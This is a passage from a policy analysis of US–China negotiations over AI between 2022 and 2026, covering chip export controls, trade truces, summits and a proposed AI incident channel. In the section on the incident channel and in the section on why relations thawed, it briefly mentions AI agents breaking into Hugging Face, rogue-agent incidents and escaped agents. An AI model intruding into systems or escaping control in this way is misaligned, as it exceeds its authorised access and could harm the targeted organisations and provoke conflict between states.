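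Missiles also cost both governments money and earned them none, so giving them up was a saving. Nixon negotiated partly because America could not afford a faster arms race during the Vietnam War. Frontier AI, by contrast, brings in tens of billions of dollars a year, and companies would lose some of that in a slowdown. Reagan could trade away American missiles, with the Senate's consent, because the government owned them, whereas private companies own America's frontier models.

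Another difference makes agreement more likely. A larger American arsenal was mainly a danger to the Soviet Union, and America had little fear that the weapons would act on their own. Fear of losing control of its own AI could give America a reason for restraint that Nixon did not have when he decided to keep MIRVs. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the risk of AI accidents is harder to grasp than the danger of the atomic bomb, which the world had seen destroy two cities before Baruch presented his plan.

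## What US–China dealings over AI show, 2022 to 2026

Between October 2022 and November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on AI chips several times and loosened them at least twice. American and Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI in only some of those years. This variation allows a rough test of how pressure affects China's willingness to negotiate. Talks should have gone better after Washington tightened the controls if pressure makes China more willing, and worse if it makes China less willing.

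| When | Pressure or relief | Official AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment | none for a year |
| October 2023 | US tightens the controls | four weeks later, the leaders agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | controls stay in place | talks in Geneva, no agreement |
| November–December 2024 | US tightens the controls again, two weeks after the leaders meet | joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
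| 2025 | China restricts rare earths, the two agree on a truce, US allows sales of better chips | none |
| May 2026 | truce holds | the leaders agree on a new dialogue |
| September 2026 | the two extend the truce | first session, and agreement on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips | three days later, the leaders discuss human control of AI |

These dates don't clearly show either pattern. Talks came soon after some of the tightenings, but none followed for months after Washington eased its controls in 2025.

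### Controls first, talks later

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. It planned to refuse most applications. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Washington wanted to deny China the technology and did not name anything China could do to get the controls lifted. The lack of Chinese concessions is therefore weak evidence about what the same controls could achieve in a bargain.

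China complained to the World Trade Organization and, in August 2023, began restricting its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The two governments held no official AI talks in the year after the American rule, but other disputes could explain that. China had already suspended some military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and a Chinese balloon over American territory worsened relations in February 2023.

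In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would discuss AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi appeared serious about wanting an emergency channel. China took part even though Washington had tightened the chip controls four weeks earlier. The controls may not have been why it did, because both governments had other reasons to meet. In a 2023 Carnegie Endowment review of the summit, Yukon Huang counted Chinese action on fentanyl ingredients and the return of military talks as the White House's main gains.

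The American delegation arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes, but four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. China's summary of the meeting also mentioned its objections to American restrictions. Sullivan later said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

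In Geneva, the controls probably gave China something to ask for, as advocates of leverage would hope, but also made American talk of safety look like another way of holding China back. The Americans were badly placed to use this leverage, because their delegates had come to discuss safety and probably had no authority to offer chips. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the US side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to see them more as it had seen climate talks, as one pillar of the wider relationship.

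Biden and Xi did reach one agreement that November, in Peru, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. It required little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance. The existing chip controls had not prevented this narrow agreement, but Washington tightened them again sixteen days later, and China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

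### China applies pressure

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI talks, but he says it showed little interest. The two countries spent much of 2025 fighting over trade, and China turned out to have a chokepoint of its own. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment.

In April China answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for several of these metals. In late September America extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of October he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended its new controls, while America suspended the ownership rule and cut some tariffs.

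Pressure worked here, much of it from China. But each government gave up only measures it could easily bring back, and neither promised to limit its AI. In December Trump also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, and China offered nothing on AI in return. The two governments had used threats to get each other to withdraw other threats, which is much easier than getting a rival to slow down an industry it considers vital.

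The H200 decision may also have been worth less to China than Washington thought. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reports. Chinese officials had also discouraged companies from buying American chips. If China's priority is self-sufficiency, the United States will not get much in return for letting it buy older American chips.

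### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model's hacking ability alarmed officials in Washington and, by American accounts, in Beijing. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two sides quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel. The Los Angeles Times reported that a senior American official said the White House wanted to use the meeting to "open up a conversation". Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within weeks.

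This sequence fits poorly with the argument that strength makes a rival more willing to negotiate. The United States had just shown that it was well ahead, yet it was the side that became more interested in talking. China had said since Woodside that it wanted a channel.

The two governments described the May summit differently. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) contrasts an American account full of practical deals with a Chinese one built around a doctrine of stable relations. Bessent emphasised keeping AI models from non-state groups. On 19 May, when it confirmed the dialogue, China's foreign ministry spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A slowdown would fit poorly with the aim of promoting development.

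Trade negotiators had also taken over coordinating the talks, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai noted, citing Reuters. The scholars expected the discussions to focus on export controls and the governance of AI models. In principle, this made it easier than it had been in Geneva to trade chips for safety commitments. But the US Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and Bessent had disagreed with its head, Howard Lutnick, over how strict they should be.

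Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected further American controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Trump, meanwhile, says that America is leading "by a lot". If officials in both capitals believe the other side agreed to talk because it was losing, both will expect better terms if they wait. Fearon thinks this kind of mutual optimism can prevent a deal.

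### The incident channel

The first session of the new dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Bessent called the wider meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

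A few days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The channel could prevent an accident from starting a conflict. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Beijing might otherwise assume that Washington had ordered the attack.

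A US–China channel for AI incidents would need rules before the two governments could use it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two countries would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks technical staff would have to run the channel, and that its survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

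Each government would have to trust the other with damaging information. A warning about an escaped AI agent might reveal a flaw the other side could exploit, so a government might delay the warning until it was no longer useful.

### Pressure three days before a summit

On 10 November Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American group that promotes ties with China, that he hoped to use the coming summit in Shenzhen to discuss the warning channel and exchange methods for testing advanced models. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same dinner that the two countries should make cooperation their main theme and manage their differences, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The state-run China Daily responded less warmly in *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial that accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting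 AI cooperation while restricting technology exports.

Four days after the editorial, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. The restriction probably mattered more to Chinese companies than the H200 did, because they rent a lot of computing power abroad. According to Global Times (2026), China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

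This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether new pressure would stop the two leaders from talking, and they still talked. But cancelling a summit that China was hosting would have embarrassed Xi, and the talks required China to give up nothing. The talks show that Beijing would tolerate some pressure while discussing AI, but they don't show that pressure would get it to accept limits. Chinese negotiators might also have offered more without the new rule.

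The AI dialogue seems to have slowed after September. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November. But in December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* called the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism unclear. It cited the South China Morning Post as saying that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

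The delay might be a quiet response to the chip rule, or just a scheduling problem. If China was punishing America for the rule, it was doing so selectively, because trade talks continued. American and Chinese officials discussed farm products in Beijing in late November, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*.

### What they have agreed

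Neither government has accepted a slowdown. The table separates what both have confirmed from what only one has announced.

| Subject | What both governments have confirmed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | humans should control the decision to use them | any way to check |
| AI dialogue | it exists, and covers risks and benefits | a regular schedule and published results |
| Incident channel | they will set one up | a public definition of an incident and of who must report it |
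| Military AI | AI should stay under human control in general | Chinese confirmation of the specific military pledge that Bessent described |
| Testing of advanced models | nothing specific | Chinese confirmation that the two will exchange methods |
| Speed of development | nothing | any limit on either country |

Bessent's announcement that humans would stay involved in military decisions settled little. No written statement released after the talks included this pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentioned human control but not military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. A commander might satisfy the pledge by approving each strike separately, or by approving an entire operation and letting AI choose every target.

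After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and a serious slowdown could well do that. In September he had rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks significant safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely until there is a major incident.

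### How Chinese experts answer calls to slow down

At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese experts responded to Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

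Neither man speaks for the government, but their view is consistent with the foreign ministry's emphasis on development. Amodei in particular was also unlikely to persuade them. His 30 November essay called for American limits on AI development but also supported three bills that would tighten export controls, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he wanted China to slow down more than America would.

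Gao did accept some limits, saying they should target systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. That overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that a company subject to any such rule may not know in advance when a model will cross the line. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

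Other Chinese scholars also favour narrow agreements. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. She finds it remarkable that they went more than two years without official AI talks while incidents involving frontier systems increased. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on testing, joint exercises and shared definitions.

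In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a more ambitious suggestion, that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This could slow releases slightly but, like American companies' own delays, would not necessarily slow development.

### What American analysts disagree about

American analysts are divided over whether China's lack of interest in a race to AGI is sincere. Sullivan thinks it is, and says that Chinese leaders are less convinced than Americans that AGI is coming and so find loss of control abstract. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment notes that many people in Washington can't believe this and suspect a secret programme. He also points out that when Trump visited Beijing in May, investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

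Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, is more suspicious. He told the Los Angeles Times that China had not fallen behind by choice. Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", he said, and leaders of the top laboratories had complained about their shortage of computing power.

Whether pressure could work depends on who is right. If Remler is right, China badly wants more chips, and America could ask for a lot in return. If Sullivan is right, China sees less to gain and less to fear from frontier AI, so evidence of danger might persuade it more than access to chips would. If money is the main obstacle, as Sheehan suggests it partly is, relaxing the controls would help Chinese companies less than either side assumes.

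Remler's view also implies a risk in using the controls as leverage in negotiations. The Los Angeles Times describes an American worry that China could present itself as the weaker party to win better terms, as Washington believes China did when it joined the World Trade Organization. The risk would be particularly high in an agreement that gave China chips immediately in return for later restraint.

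Analysts agree less about where the present talks could lead. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thinks talks could still build confidence. VOA reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings hopes even a modest agreement could become a foundation for more. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that formal talks on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers, because they thought the winner of the AI race would take everything. The two governments have since started a dialogue, but it is not the kind of negotiation Mehta meant.

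### Why relations thawed

Four explanations for the thaw are plausible, and each fits some events better than others.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it struggles to explain |
|---|---|---|
| America's lead | Trump's confidence in talking | Geneva's failure, when America was also ahead |
| Shared fear | AI's return to the agenda after Mythos | the slow follow-up after September |
| Economic leverage | the truce, and China's mild response to November's chip rule | AI's absence from the bargain in 2025 |
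| The leaders' own interests | warm summits with vague results | the lack of AI talks after Trump and Xi met in 2025 |

Chan makes the best case for the first explanation, saying that Trump's confidence in America's lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. The lead may therefore have reassured America enough to talk, whereas advocates of strength usually argue that it would frighten China into talking. It has not made Trump willing to limit American AI, and he and Bessent cite the lead as something America must keep.

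If pressure were working, China should have offered to limit its own frontier models after the US tightened export controls. It has not done so after any of the tightenings, and it has invested in its own chips. But it also did not break off relations over AI in November, which it might have done if pressure made it less willing to cooperate. The US has not yet offered to cap its own computing power, which would be a more informative test.

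Fear explains the timing in May better than anything else. Trump and Xi had met the previous October without starting AI talks, and the truce was already in place. Mythos was the new factor by May. The rogue-agent incidents cannot explain that first step, because the most serious ones became public in July, but they probably contributed to the incident channel in September. Fear also explains well what the two countries chose to discuss, since a warning channel addresses accidents and does nothing for trade.

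The evidence that Beijing was as frightened as Washington is weaker, and most of it comes from American officials. Fear has not led Chinese experts to support a slowdown. Not every agreement depended on such fear either, since the nuclear statement came 17 months before Mythos.

Economic leverage probably explains why Trump and Xi kept meeting. Each had learned in 2025 that the other could do serious damage, and the existing talks between trade officials then gave them a forum for AI. But a government whose main concern was the truce would not have issued a chip rule three days before a summit.

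The leaders also had political reasons to look friendly. Trump's party had lost the midterm elections, and he wanted China to buy more from American farmers. Xi was hosting a regional summit. In May, China's foreign ministry credited the two men with keeping relations steady, saying their engagement had provided "strategic direction", although diplomats would be expected to praise their own president. A thaw that depends on two people could end when either loses interest, even if neither has cheated.

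Most likely, economic leverage kept the leaders talking, and fear of what AI could do put it on their agenda. America's lead may have made Trump more comfortable discussing AI, but there is little sign that it made China more willing to accept limits. This judgment is tentative because there were so few episodes, and trade, technology and personalities were all changing at once.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, The Straits Times reports. Congress may make a bargain harder before then. Lawmakers are negotiating whether to add the export bills that Amodei supports to defence legislation due by the end of 2026. A president can relax a Commerce Department rule on his own in return for a Chinese concession, but he could not relax controls that Congress had written into law without giving him the power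 to waive them.
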